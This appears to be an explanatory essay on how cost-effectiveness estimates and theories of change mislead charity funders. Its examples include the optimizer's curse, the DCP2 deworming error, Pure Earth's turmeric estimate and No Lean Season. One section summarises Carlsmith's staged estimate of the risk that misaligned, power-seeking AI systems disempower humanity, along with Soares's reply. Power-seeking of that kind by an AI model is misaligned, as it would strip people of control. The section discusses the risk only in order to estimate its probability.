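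A list of the weak links in a project's theory of change doesn't show how its cost per life saved compares with that of other projects. The World Bank evaluation estimated this for the nutrition project, which cost $2,328 per life saved on the midterm results and $4,095 on the final ones. Immunisation in Bangladesh had cost $100 to $300 per life saved, training traditional birth attendants $220 to $800, and bringing electricity to villages at least $20,000. On the final results, the nutrition project would have needed to save almost fourteen times as many lives with the same money to match even the upper figure for immunisation.

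The comparison with immunisation is a little misleading, however, because immunisation's cost is an average over two decades. The nutrition project admitted only subdistricts where 80 percent of infants were already fully immunised, so little room remained there to save lives cheaply through immunisation. Giving families rice is a fairer comparison. In a simulation, this saved a life for $2,223, which is about half the project's cost per life saved based on its final survey, but almost the same as the cost based on its midterm survey. The case for rice therefore depends on the simulation's assumptions and on giving the final survey more weight than the midterm one.

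Funders need such estimates even when the options share a goal. In the forum discussion *How to compare theories of change in animal welfare?*, PAMC (2025) compares two charities that could both reduce the suffering of farmed animals. The Humane League presses companies to improve conditions, for instance by giving up eggs from caged hens, and the Good Food Institute promotes alternatives to animal products. Cage-free campaigns have a record of success and bring benefits within years. Alternative proteins might eventually do far more, but they face technical, legal and social obstacles. PAMC concludes that it is hard to choose between the charities without a model of how much suffering each prevents per dollar. Another participant replied that the movement probably needs both and should ask how much to give each. That depends on how much more each would achieve with additional money, which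 their theories of change don't show.

### From a chain to a cost model

*Nailing the basics* recommends using a theory of change as the blueprint for a cost-effectiveness analysis. This works well when nobody has measured the programme's whole effect. Ambitious Impact gives the example of a charity that supplies oral rehydration salts and zinc to treat diarrhoea. Health workers hand out the packets, parents keep them at home and use them when a child falls ill, and fewer children die. The researchers were confident that many health workers would do their part, but assumed only 60 percent efficacy in their cost model. The model also includes numbers for the other links, such as the share of parents who use the packets and the reduction in deaths when they do.

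The chart doesn't supply every part of the model. Researchers at Ambitious Impact usually leave hiring and office space off the chart, but the charity still has to pay for them. A chart may also omit the counterfactual, in which some families would have bought the treatment themselves.

Once a study has measured the effect from start to finish, the cost model needs fewer links than the theory of change. GiveWell's estimate that nets halve malaria deaths covers everything that happens between the bite and the death. White points out that cost-effectiveness calculations use a programme's average effect. The estimate for the Bangladesh project combined its costs, the population it covered, its measured effect on malnutrition and the known relation between malnutrition and death. It left out the links involving mothers-in-law and growth charts. An estimate with fewer guesses is easier to trust,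 but an analyst would have to put the links back to find out how much the cost would fall if the workers learned to read the charts.

Average figures for each link can also mislead. Suppose 50 of a village's 100 children are malnourished and extra food helps only those 50. A programme that feeds 50 children helps about 25 if it chooses them at random and 50 if it chooses only malnourished children. Coverage is 50 percent either way, so a model that multiplies coverage by the average effect on all the village's children gives the same estimate for both.

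A model that follows a single chain will miss other routes to the same result. The World Bank evaluation found that electricity reduced child deaths through higher incomes, better health services, easier sterilisation of water and health information on television. Together these lowered mortality by 25 deaths per 1,000 children, so a model of the television route alone would have understated the benefit. If only one of two independent routes needs to work, and each has a 30 percent chance, the overall chance of success is 51 percent. Treating both as necessary steps would give 9 percent.

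Feedback loops are harder to include because a later step changes an earlier one. If more people buy alternative proteins, their friends may try them too, which raises sales again. PAMC suggests the Bass diffusion model, a standard way to model how a product's existing users influence new ones. An analyst has to run such a model period by period, since the effect of a grant depends on how far the product has already spread.

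When results are measured can matter even without a loop. White suggests that the Bangladesh project may at first have caused conflict between women and their families, and that a later survey might have found benefits as women's status improved. This is speculation, but a cost per life based on the final survey would miss any such later benefits.

Harmful side effects are also easy to leave out, because the people who run a programme usually draw the chart. The World Bank's social funds paid for local projects, and their managers expected government agencies to learn from the funds' methods. Critics said the funds were weakening those agencies by taking their staff. The evaluators tested both accounts, but a cost model based only on the managers' chart would have omitted the loss of staff.

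## When does a cost per outcome mislead?

A cost model can include every link and every side effect and still mislead a funder who uses it to pick the best option. Suppose a foundation estimates the value of thirty programmes and funds the one with the highest estimate. Each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, but the highest one is probably too high, because overestimating a programme makes it more likely to rank first. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this tendency its name.

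### Why the winning estimate is too high

The proof is short. Assume that every estimate is right on average. The winning estimate is, by definition, at least as high as the estimate for whichever option is really best. On average, then, it is at least as high as the best option's true value, and the option the funder has chosen can't be worth more than that. So:

average winning estimate ≥ true value of the best option ≥ average true value of the option chosen

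The first and last quantities are equal only if the errors never affect the choice. Otherwise the funder should expect to be disappointed.

The disappointment can be large. If three options are all worth zero and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With thirty such options, it averages about 2, according to Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. A funder who searches more widely will find better options if there are any, but will also overestimate the winner by more.

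Real differences between the options reduce the problem. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives these results for three options, with the gaps between them measured in standard deviations of the errors.

| Gap between true values | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

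The original paper reported 0.22 instead of 0.54 for a gap of 1 because of a simulation error, which made the curse look milder than it is.

A funding bar has a similar effect to picking a winner, since some programmes clear it only because their estimates are too high. In 2025, GiveWell estimated that its grants averaged 16 times its benchmark, when its bar was generally 8 times. Staff already shrink some inputs, which removes part of the bias, but nobody can tell from that average how much is left.

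If all the estimates are equally rough, and the funder had no reason beforehand to expect more of one option than another, the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice, though the funder will expect too much from it. When some estimates are much rougher than others, the option with the highest estimate may not be the best choice, because rougher estimates can be too high by a larger amount.

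### Shrinking the estimates

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, argued in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) that donors should adjust rough estimates before comparing them. He didn't mention the optimizer's curse directly, as Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) notes, but his remedy was similar to Smith and Winkler's "disciplined skepticism". The donor starts with a prior, which is what they would expect of an option before seeing its estimate, and moves further towards the estimate the more reliable it is. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls extreme estimates back towards the prior.

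Karnofsky gave the example of a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and another with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, adjusted for small numbers of reviews by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66. The same formula would give the first restaurant 3.97 and the second 4.70.

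Charities don't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky proposed weighting the prior and the estimate by how uncertain each one is. If both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the weight is 1 divided by the square of the standard deviation:

adjusted estimate = (prior mean ÷ s² + estimate ÷ e²) ÷ (1 ÷ s² + 1 ÷ e²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the prior and e is the standard deviation of the error in the estimate. Suppose a donor thinks options like these do 1 unit of good per dollar on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Programme A is estimated to do 3 units per dollar, with an error of 0.5, and Programme B is estimated to do 10, with an error of 5.

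- A's estimate has a weight of 4 against the prior's 1, so the adjusted figure is (1 + 12) ÷ 5 = 2.6.
- B's estimate has a weight of only 0.04, so the adjusted figure is (1 + 0.4) ÷ 1.04, or about 1.35.

B looked more than three times as good as A, and now it looks about half as good. A donor who had halved B's estimate as a precaution would still have chosen B. Karnofsky objected to such arbitrary discounts because the right discount depends on how rough the estimate is, how strong the prior is and how far apart the two are.

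Karnofsky took the idea further in GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the error in a back-of-the-envelope estimate is as large as the estimate. The donor should then adjust an estimate of 1 down to 0.5, but an estimate of 10 down to about 0.1. Past a certain point, a higher estimate should make the donor expect less. Toby Ord, a philosopher who co-founded the donors' group Giving What We Can, doubted that the error should grow that fast. Karnofsky replied that he was keeping constant the chance that the programme is no better than average, which seemed right to him for estimates this rough.

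In this model, more evidence raises the adjusted estimate more than a higher initial estimate does. One estimate of 2 shrinks to 0.4, but four independent, equally rough estimates of 2 shrink to 1. Karnofsky used this to defend GiveWell's habit of checking a charity from many angles. He warned that several cost-effectiveness estimates of the same programme are rarely independent, since they tend to share data and simplifications.

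### How much depends on the prior

BeerAdvocate can calculate the average rating of its beers, but nobody knows the average good done by a charity, or whether to compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, health charities or all charities. David Barry, a commenter on Karnofsky's first post, showed how much assumptions about the comparison group matter. He started from an estimate of about $100 per life saved by treating parasitic worms and assumed that it described a charity in the top 5 percent. A typical charity would then save a life for about $4,500 if cost-effectiveness varies by a factor of 10,000 across the middle 95 percent of such charities, but for about $260 if it varies only by a factor of ten.

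A funder with many similar options can estimate the prior from the options themselves, as in hierarchical Bayesian analysis. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, reports that Smith and Winkler used this method. It would suit a choice among thirty vaccination programmes better than one between mosquito nets and mathematical research. Karnofsky thought his intuition took in more information than any formula he could justify, although he admitted that trusting it can be an excuse for believing what one wants.

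Other critics objected to the shape of the prior. Carl Shulman pointed out in the comments on the second post that a normal distribution makes extreme values almost impossible. Someone who held such a prior could never accept that one charity was 100 times as good as one at the 90th percentile, whatever the evidence. But vaccinating people in poor countries seems to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charity in rich ones. Shulman also cited smallpox vaccination and the Green Revolution in farming. Karnofsky agreed that a normal prior over lives saved was unreasonable, but considered a lognormal one defensible and thought his argument would broadly hold for other shapes too. Ord thought even a lognormal distribution made great successes too rare, and it also excludes programmes that do harm.

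The last two priors in the table below have a heavier upper tail because they add a few exceptional options, worth about 10 units each, to the ordinary ones.

| Prior | A, adjusted | B, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 1, standard deviation 1 | 2.6 | 1.35 |
| Mean 1, standard deviation 5 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| As the first, but 1 option in 100 is exceptional | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| As the first, but 1 option in 20 is exceptional | 2.6 | 3.1 |

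B ranks above A if at least about one option in thirty is exceptional. So Karnofsky is right that a donor can't rank A and B by their estimates alone, but his critics are also right that a bell-shaped prior can determine the ranking before anyone looks at the evidence. The philosopher Nick Beckstead found Karnofsky's prior fairly reasonable for health charities in poor countries, where there is some record of how much programmes vary, but implausible for charity in general.

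### The deworming error

Shrinkage requires some idea of how large the error might be, and people can badly underestimate that. In 2006, *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*, a major reference work on global health, put the cost of treating children for intestinal worms at $3.41 per DALY. Only hygiene promotion ranked higher. An article in *The Lancet* cited the report's deworming figures, and charity evaluators, including GiveWell, used them.

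In 2011 GiveWell's staff tried to find out where the figure came from, partly because another study had put the cost at $280. They got the spreadsheet after months of correspondence with six scholars. GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* describes five mistakes in it, and the scholars confirmed the main ones. Correcting the five mistakes raised the cost to $326.43 per DALY, almost 100 times the published figure.

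Nearly all the supposed benefit came from curing one symptom, a lasting mental impairment that roundworm causes in some children. Three of the mistakes affected it:

- The spreadsheet counted every child at risk as having the impairment, when only about 5 percent of them do. This overstated the number of cases 20 times.
- It took a rate for children aged 5 to 14 and treated it as a rate for the whole population, which overstated the number about 5 times more.
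- The official list of severity weights had swapped this impairment with another symptom, blocked intestines, so the spreadsheet used 0.463 instead of 0.024. On that scale, blindness is 0.6.

A simple comparison with official figures would have exposed the problem. The spreadsheet's figures implied that the impairment caused about 11 million DALYs a year among children of that age in Latin America, while the official total for all roundworm symptoms in the same group was 31,000. GiveWell suggested that the mistake lasted five years partly because costs per DALY are unintuitive, so readers can't easily tell when one is absurd.

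GiveWell thought the corrected figure was too pessimistic because it ignored lasting effects, and made its own best estimate of $30 to $80. On that estimate, the published figure was still roughly 10 to 20 times too low, although deworming remained a promising programme. Happier Lives Institute's *Deworming and decay* later objected that GiveWell's own deworming model assumed 40 years of higher income with no decline, which conflicted with the data from the main study behind it. Unlike a misread table, a problem with an assumption like this can go unnoticed however carefully people check the arithmetic.

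### A year of healthy life for a dollar

A cost per outcome can mislead when the arithmetic is correct but there is little evidence behind it. In 2019 researchers from Stanford University and icddr,b, a health research centre in Bangladesh, found that lead chromate was poisoning people in the countryside. People in the spice trade were adding the bright yellow pigment to turmeric to make it look better. The researchers helped the food safety authority crack down, and the share of turmeric containing lead fell from 47 percent to zero by 2021. Pure Earth, a non-profit that works on lead poisoning, estimated that this cost about $560,000 and would avert the equivalent of a million DALYs, with four-fifths of that benefit coming from higher incomes. That comes to about $0.56 each, which Pure Earth reported as just under $1. It put the figure for GiveDirectly's cash transfers at $836.

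Pure Earth called the analysis preliminary and listed its weak points. The researchers had tested the blood of 1,398 women and children before and after the crackdown, with no comparison group. Pure Earth then assumed that half the country had benefited as much as the people tested, and that without the project the practice would have lasted eight more years. One reader noted that in the model each lost IQ point cuts income by 2.1 percent, but GiveWell's work suggested about 0.67 percent. Using the lower figure raises the cost to only about $1.20. Cash would be as good only if the benefit were about 1,500 times smaller, so corrections of this size don't change which option is better.

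The size of the claim is the stronger reason for doubt. About 86 percent of GiveDirectly's spending reaches poor families, so $836 of spending gives them roughly $719. If Pure Earth is right, $1 spent on turmeric did as much good as that $719. An estimate like this needs a theory that explains specifically why such an opportunity existed and why the people who stood to gain hadn't already taken it.

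A very large multiple is believable for turmeric. A family can't see lead in the spice and may prefer the brighter root. The benefit of keeping lead out is spread over millions of people, so no single family has much reason to pay for a campaign. The researchers had also only just identified turmeric as the main source, so they had something new to tell the government. These reasons don't show whether the right multiple is 50 or 1,500.

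It also leaves out how the crackdown worked. Another reader asked about this and about how organised the sellers were, pointing out that many poor countries have laws they lack the staff to enforce. A funder who wants to repeat the project in northern India needs to know both, just as the salt campaigners needed to know whether food companies expected inspections.

*Karthik Tadepalli's Quick takes* argues that estimates made before a programme has run systematically overstate its cost-effectiveness, and that it's unfair to compare them with GiveWell's figures for programmes that are already running. According to *Is GiveWell underestimating the health value of lead*, GiveWell estimated that a grant to Pure Earth was 18 times as cost-effective as cash transfers, compared with about 15 times for AMF's best programme. Pure Earth's own figure for turmeric was 1,500. The grant paid for different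 work, so GiveWell's estimate doesn't refute the turmeric one, but it is a safer guide to the next lead project.

### Benefits that arrive only past a threshold

Even an accurate record of past results can be a poor guide if the benefits arrive all at once. In *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, Côté and Steuwer (2022) accuse charity evaluators of "myopic marginalism", the assumption that the next dollar will achieve about as much as the last. That assumption is reasonable for mosquito nets, but not for a rock that takes two people to lift. A farmer who saw one worker fail to move the rock would be wrong to conclude that adding a second would also achieve nothing.

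Their main examples are harmful customs such as female genital mutilation. Where men refuse to marry uncut women, a family that gives up the practice alone harms its daughter's prospects. Once enough families have given it up, the rest have no reason to continue. Footbinding in China lasted a thousand years and ended within a generation, after a large enough minority had stopped. A charity that persuades families one at a time may therefore appear to achieve nothing until it reaches the tipping point, after which the remaining families stop too.

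The usual reply is to use expected value. Suppose a campaign needs 100 contributions of $1,000, and success would do as much good as saving 200 lives. Fewer than 100 contributions achieve nothing, and any beyond 100 add nothing. One more contribution makes a difference only if exactly 99 other people give, so its expected value is the probability of that multiplied by 200 lives.

| What the donor believes about the others | Chance that exactly 99 give | Expected lives saved by $1,000 |
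|---|---|---|
| Any number from 0 to 199 will give, all equally likely | 0.5% | 1 |
| Each of 200 people has a 50% chance of giving | 5.6% | 11 |
| Each of 200 people has a 30% chance of giving | Less than 1 in 100 million | Almost 0 |

At GiveWell's figure of $3,700 per life saved, $1,000 spent on nets saves about 0.27 lives. Giving the $1,000 to the campaign is better if the chance that it makes the difference is above roughly 1 in 740. Cost-effectiveness analysis can therefore handle a threshold in principle. If the donor is uncertain enough about how much others will give, the expected benefit rises smoothly with each contribution, even though the benefit itself comes all at once.

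The reply works only if the donor has some basis for the probabilities. In the first row, extending the range to 1,999 contributors would cut the expected value to 0.1 lives, and nets would have the higher expected value. Côté and Steuwer argue that nobody knows where the tipping point is for an oppressive custom, and that past cases are too few or too different to show it. If so, the donor's range may be little more than a guess. Côté and Steuwer agree that the calculation is easy for a water treatment plant, where engineers know the fixed cost.

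They also consider the Shapley value, which gives each person a share of the gains from cooperation equal to the average of what they add across every order in which people might join. The two people who lift the rock each get half the credit. But calculating the Shapley value also requires knowing how many people are needed to lift the rock.

A funder who can pay for all 100 contributions avoids much of the difficulty, since $100,000 would save 200 lives at $500 per life. A smaller donor could pledge $1,000 on condition that 99 others do the same, but neither approach helps if the threshold is unknown.

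The criticism applies more to the simple practice it describes than to the best current work. GiveWell's model of the $276 million net grant, for example, accounted for other funders and for nets that people already had. Coefficient Giving makes grants to change policy and estimates their chance of success, though it says that this takes judgement calls. When it compared its methods with GiveWell's in 2022, the same grants looked 18 percent more cost-effective under its own. This gap is small compared with the others in this section, but both funders could still be wrong.

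### What goes unmeasured

Côté and Steuwer's more troubling point is that some kinds of options are less likely to get an estimate at all. When they wrote, several randomised trials supported each of GiveWell's nine top charities. Trials suit goods that some people receive and others don't, such as nets and pills. They are much harder to run on a national law or a custom that a whole society shares. Without a trial there may be no estimate, and an option with no estimate never enters the ranking. It then gets less money, so nobody collects the data that might have produced an estimate. Effects in the distant future drop out in much the same way.

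They compare this to using an instrument that usually detects success in one type of programme but almost never in another. Suppose half the programmes of each type are effective. The instrument detects 90 percent of the effective health programmes but only 5 percent of the effective campaigns against harmful customs, and it never gives a false positive. If it detects nothing, the chance that a health programme is effective falls from 50 percent to 9 percent, while the chance for a campaign falls only to 49 percent. A funder would therefore be wrong to treat the two results alike.

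A cost per outcome can also leave out harms that are hard to measure. Côté and Steuwer cite economists who worry that when charities provide health care, governments scale back their own, which weakens the state over time. Counting only the effects that trials can detect may therefore overstate the value of direct aid as well as understate the value of its alternatives.

GiveWell has defended its approach by saying that it prefers strong evidence that a donation does a lot of good to weak evidence that it does far more. Côté and Steuwer accept that donors may take this attitude to uncertainty but deny that they all must. They add that if every donor always prefers the stronger evidence, health and income will always be chosen over justice and liberty. They also concede that up to three-quarters of the social programmes tested in one American review had no measurable benefit, which is a good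 reason not to expect much from an untested one.

Under shrinkage, an option with no usable estimate should get the prior mean, which was 1 in the earlier example. It would then rank below programme A, at 2.6, but above a programme with a solid estimate of 0.5. Leaving the option off the list treats its value as zero, and a funder should do that only with a reason to think such options are worthless.

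### GiveWell's reviews of its own grants

Funders can check whether an estimate was misleading by returning to it after the money has been spent. GiveWell published its first "lookbacks" in July 2025. In these reviews, usually done two or three years after a grant, staff use what has happened since to make a new estimate and compare it with the original.

| Grant | Later estimate compared with the original |
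|---|---|
| New Incentives, Nigeria: $17 million initial grant | About twice as cost-effective |
| AMF nets, DRC: 2023 grant | About the same |

New Incentives pays small sums to parents in northern Nigeria who bring their children for routine vaccinations. GiveWell reviewed its results from 2021 to 2023, and staff repeated the finding in a 2026 webinar, *Looking Back to Give Better*. GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* reports that, twelve days after the review was published, staff had found an error that needed correcting in its estimates. They then rechecked both that review and one of a grant to Helen Keller, a charity that runs a vitamin A programme.

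GiveWell concluded, partly from its comparison of children born before and after a net campaign, that the campaigns had cut the risk of child death by about 25 percent. This is a better test than most because it doesn't simply reuse the trial results behind the original estimate. But the size of the reduction remains uncertain, since the result for the first year after a campaign could be due to chance.

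The optimiser's curse implies that later estimates should be lower on average, and neither of these is. That is mildly encouraging, and consistent with GiveWell having shrunk its inputs at least enough to correct for the curse, but two grants are too few to tell. If later estimates typically differ from the originals by a factor of two in either direction, GiveWell would need about 60 reviews to detect an average overestimate of 20 percent.

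Which grants are reviewed matters as well as how many. GiveWell's *May 2026 updates* (2026) says that staff review only a subset of completed grants. Grants with good data are easier to review, and their original estimates may also have been the most reliable. GiveWell found it harder to review three grants, totaling $13 million, that paid for advice to governments. A random sample would give a fairer picture of the portfolio, even if some reviews ended without a figure.

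A lookback can also correct only the parts of an estimate that staff have learned more about since the grant. It can show that more children were vaccinated than expected, or that delivery cost less. But if both estimates use the same moral weights, or the same assumption about how childhood illness affects adult income, comparing them won't reveal even a large error in those inputs.

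## When does a theory of change mislead?

Suppose a plan has ten links, and each has an 80 percent chance of holding regardless of the others. The whole plan then has about an 11 percent chance of success. Someone who checks the links one at a time will find that each will probably hold, and may conclude that the plan will probably work.

### Why detail is persuasive

Adding detail to a story can make it seem more likely even though it makes it less likely. In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The longer story can't be more likely,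 because whenever it comes true, the shorter one does too. Yet the second group's average estimate was 0.47 percent, compared with 0.14 percent for the first group.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called this the conjunction fallacy. In their best-known example, they described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination, and asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. 85 percent chose the second. The extra detail fits Linda's description, just as an invasion gives a reason for a diplomatic break. People seem to mistake how well a story fits together for how likely it is.

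A theory of change gives a reason at every step, so it can lead readers into the same mistake. A donor who doubts that a small charity can prevent strokes may find the claim plausible after reading that the government will limit salt, companies will change their recipes and people will eat less of it. Listing the steps doesn't make a plan less likely to succeed if it always depended on them, as Weiss's job-training scheme depended on her fifteen assumptions before she wrote them down. But the list gives no reason for more confidence until someone has checked it.

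People often judge a combination of events to be more likely than one of those events alone, but they make this mistake less often when they count cases. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65 percent of the group gave a higher figure for the second question. When they asked another group how many out of 100 men fitted each description, only 25 percent gave a higher figure for the second. A funder can imagine 100 plans like the one proposed and count how many would still be on track after each link.

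### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying the probabilities of the links together can also make a good plan look hopeless. In *The multiple stage fallacy*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to a forecast that the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination, and put Trump's chance at 2 percent, close to the chance of winning six coin tosses in a row. Trump won the nomination. This doesn't prove Silver wrong, since events with a 2 percent chance sometimes happen, but Yudkowsky thought the method was biased towards low answers.

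One reason is that later stages usually become more likely once the earlier ones have succeeded. Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's suspicion that Silver judged the later stages by what he believed about Trump in August, without imagining how a run of victories would change that view. Suppose the ten-link plan relies on a government department that is equally likely to be competent or incompetent. Each link has a 99 percent chance of holding if the department is competent and a 61 percent chance if it isn't. Each link still has an 80 percent chance overall, but the whole plan has a 46 percent chance of success instead of 11 percent.

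Another reason is that people who have learned to distrust overconfidence avoid high probabilities. In late March 2016, prediction markets gave Trump a 75 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. According to the article *Multiple stage fallacy*, that implied about an 80 percent chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90 percent chance of getting through the convention. Either figure might have sounded rash on its own. If someone never gives a stage more than a 90 percent chance, dividing a plan into twenty stages lowers their estimate of its success to 12 percent or less.

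The list of stages may also leave out other ways to reach the goal. If three independent routes each have an 11 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 29 percent. If the routes share five of their ten links, it falls to 23 percent, because one failure can then block all three. Other routes also reduce the difference a funder makes. With two independent routes already under way, the chance of success is 20 percent, so paying for a third adds about 9 percentage points, not 11.

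*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* suggests that people can also make the opposite mistake, making an event look likely by listing many ways it could happen and slightly overestimating the chance of each. Ten independent routes at 10 percent each give a 65 percent chance that at least one succeeds. If the true chance for each route is 2 percent, the combined chance is only 18 percent.

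Yudkowsky advises against reasoning in stages at all, which seems too strong. Multiplying the probabilities of the stages is correct if every stage is necessary and each probability assumes that the earlier stages succeeded, while a single overall guess is prone to the conjunction fallacy. Counting how many of 100 plans would get through each stage also helps, because each count starts with only the plans that got through the earlier stages.

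### Carlsmith's estimate and Soares's reply

In April 2021 Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at the funder now called Coefficient Giving, used a chain of stages to estimate the risk from AI systems that seek power against their designers' intentions. He considered systems that can make plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as scientific research or persuasion. The chain in his report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), ends in a disaster instead of a goal, but the arithmetic is the same.

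| Stage, by 2070 | Chance, given the earlier stages | Chance of reaching this point |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems are possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look useful | 40% | 21% |
| Misaligned systems seek power and do great damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
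| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from about 5 percent to more than 10. Small changes at each stage would be enough to produce this increase, since adding ten percentage points to each of the first five gives 12 percent. Anyone who slightly underrates every stage will underestimate the overall probability by about as much.

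Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, thought Carlsmith's 5 percent was much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he used a shorter version of the argument with three stages and gave them probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to about 77 percent. He thought even this was probably too low, partly because he hadn't properly corrected for the multiple-stage fallacy. He also expected some catastrophes to happen in ways the three stages exclude, such as someone deploying a dangerous system by accident.

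The fallacy can't explain most of the gap between 5 and 77 percent, because Soares multiplied stages too. The date by which such systems become possible can't explain most of it either, since replacing Carlsmith's 65 percent for that stage with Soares's 85 raises the total only to 6.7 percent. Comparing the stages shows that their main disagreement is about what happens afterwards, though it doesn't settle who is right. Soares expected that a system with slightly better reasoning might suddenly be able to do something decisive, such as design microscopic machines that kill everyone. Carlsmith replied that technologies often improve gradually, and that the first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet.

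Other reviewers also disagreed widely. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* gives their median estimate as about 9 percent, and a few were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's way of dividing the question. Carlsmith made clear that his total covers only one route to catastrophe, not all existential risk from AI.

### No Lean Season

A chain's probabilities are easier to judge when someone can test the links, but even then the chain can mislead. In the Rangpur region of northern Bangladesh, farm work is scarce and food is expensive in the months before the main rice harvest. About a third of poor rural households send someone, usually a man, to work elsewhere temporarily. Others would like to but can't afford the bus fare. A programme called No Lean Season offered them a small loan for the journey. The theory was that the borrower would travel, find work and bring money home, and the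 family would eat better.

The early evidence was good. GiveWell's *Conditional Subsidies for Seasonal Labor Migration in Northern Bangladesh* (2017) describes a 2008 trial with 1,900 households. In the control group, 36.0 percent of households sent a migrant, compared with 35.9 percent of those given only information, 56.8 percent of those offered credit and 59.0 percent of those offered cash. This suggests that the families lacked money more than information. Households that sent a migrant because of the offer ate about 500 more calories per person a day.

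Evidence Action, a non-profit that expands programmes with good trial results, took up the idea. In November 2017 GiveWell named No Lean Season one of its top charities and estimated that it was about five times as cost-effective as cash transfers. By then a trial of a much larger version was under way, with offers to about 158,000 households.

The table shows how much each trial raised the share of households that sent a migrant. The later results come from *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale*, a preliminary draft by Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues (2023).

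| Trial | Share of eligible households offered help in each village | Rise in migration |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 14% | 22 points |
| 2013 | 10% or 35% | Researchers judged the trial a failure |
| 2014 | 14% | 25 points |
| 2014 | 70% | 40 points |
| 2017, original districts | All | 4 points, possibly chance |
| 2018, original districts | All | 12 points |
| 2018, new districts | All | None found |

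The researchers came to suspect a fault in how staff delivered the loans. *Lessons learned from a scaleup of a seasonal migration RCT in Bangladesh* (Bryan, Mobarak and colleagues, 2019) explains that the organisers expected to find 72,000 eligible households in 2017. They set a target of 40,000 loans, enough for the third of households that would have migrated anyway and the 22 percent that would go only with a loan. Loan officers then found about 150,000 eligible households, but local regulations kept the target at 40,000. About 50,000 of the 150,000 would have sent someone without help, so the officers could meet the whole target without causing any additional household to send a migrant.

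The officers also had a reason to do this. A survey after the season found that 85 percent of them had a loan target, and most hit it almost exactly. A family that already plans to send someone will readily take an interest-free loan, while one that has never thought of it needs persuading and may still refuse.

The 2018 trial gives this explanation some support. Evidence Action dropped the targets and told officers to look for people who needed a loan to travel, and migration rose by 12 points in the original districts, still far below 40. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the officers had too little time to visit everyone properly. Only about half of the eligible households remembered an offer, and those most likely to migrate anyway were the most likely to remember one. They estimate that these households received almost twice as much attention as the households that a loan could have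 helped. Their calculation assumes that the mix of households had not changed since 2008.

The programme had no measurable effect in the new districts. Poor targeting doesn't explain this, because the families there seemed much like those in the original districts. The researchers found no sign that the extra migrants were taking jobs from others and little sign that heavy rain was the cause, but they couldn't rule out some unrecorded change.

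### The assumption behind both methods

The cost-effectiveness estimate didn't reveal the mistake in the theory of change because both assumed that loans on this scale would go to people who wouldn't otherwise travel. GiveWell's cost model started with the 40-point rise in migration from the 2014 trial, because that version seemed closest to the full programme. It then multiplied the rise by 80 percent to allow for the weaker trials. At that rate, the programme needed to make about three offers for each additional migrant. At the 4-point rise measured in 2017, it would need to make 25.

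GiveWell's *Update on No Lean Season's top charity status* explains that staff cut the 80 percent figure to 40 percent after the 2017 result, which halved the programme's estimated cost-effectiveness. They did not cut the figure further because they still gave the earlier trials some weight. The original 80 percent was a guess that put a precise number on the assumption without testing it.

Members of the project had made the same assumption in words. VoxDev's *The path to scale*, which they published during the 2017 season, argued that loans reached the needy better than cash because "only those who need to migrate will do so". It did not consider that people who would migrate anyway might take most of the loans.

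Checking that each link in the theory of change happened would not have exposed the problem. In 2017 more than 90 percent of borrowers migrated. In 2018 about 41 percent of eligible households took a loan and migrated, compared with 42 percent in 2008, so the programme's own records made it look as successful as the pilot. A site visit could not have shown that a borrower would have travelled without the loan either. GiveWell's *No Lean Season site visit September 2017* records a very positive impression of the local partner's competence, along with significant open questions about monitoring.

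Checking that two steps in a theory of change both happened doesn't show that one caused the other. That takes a comparison group. Bryan and colleagues recommend that programmes measure outcomes instead of counting loans, which is sound advice but not enough. Migration was an outcome, and almost every borrower migrated, but that didn't show how many would have migrated without a loan.

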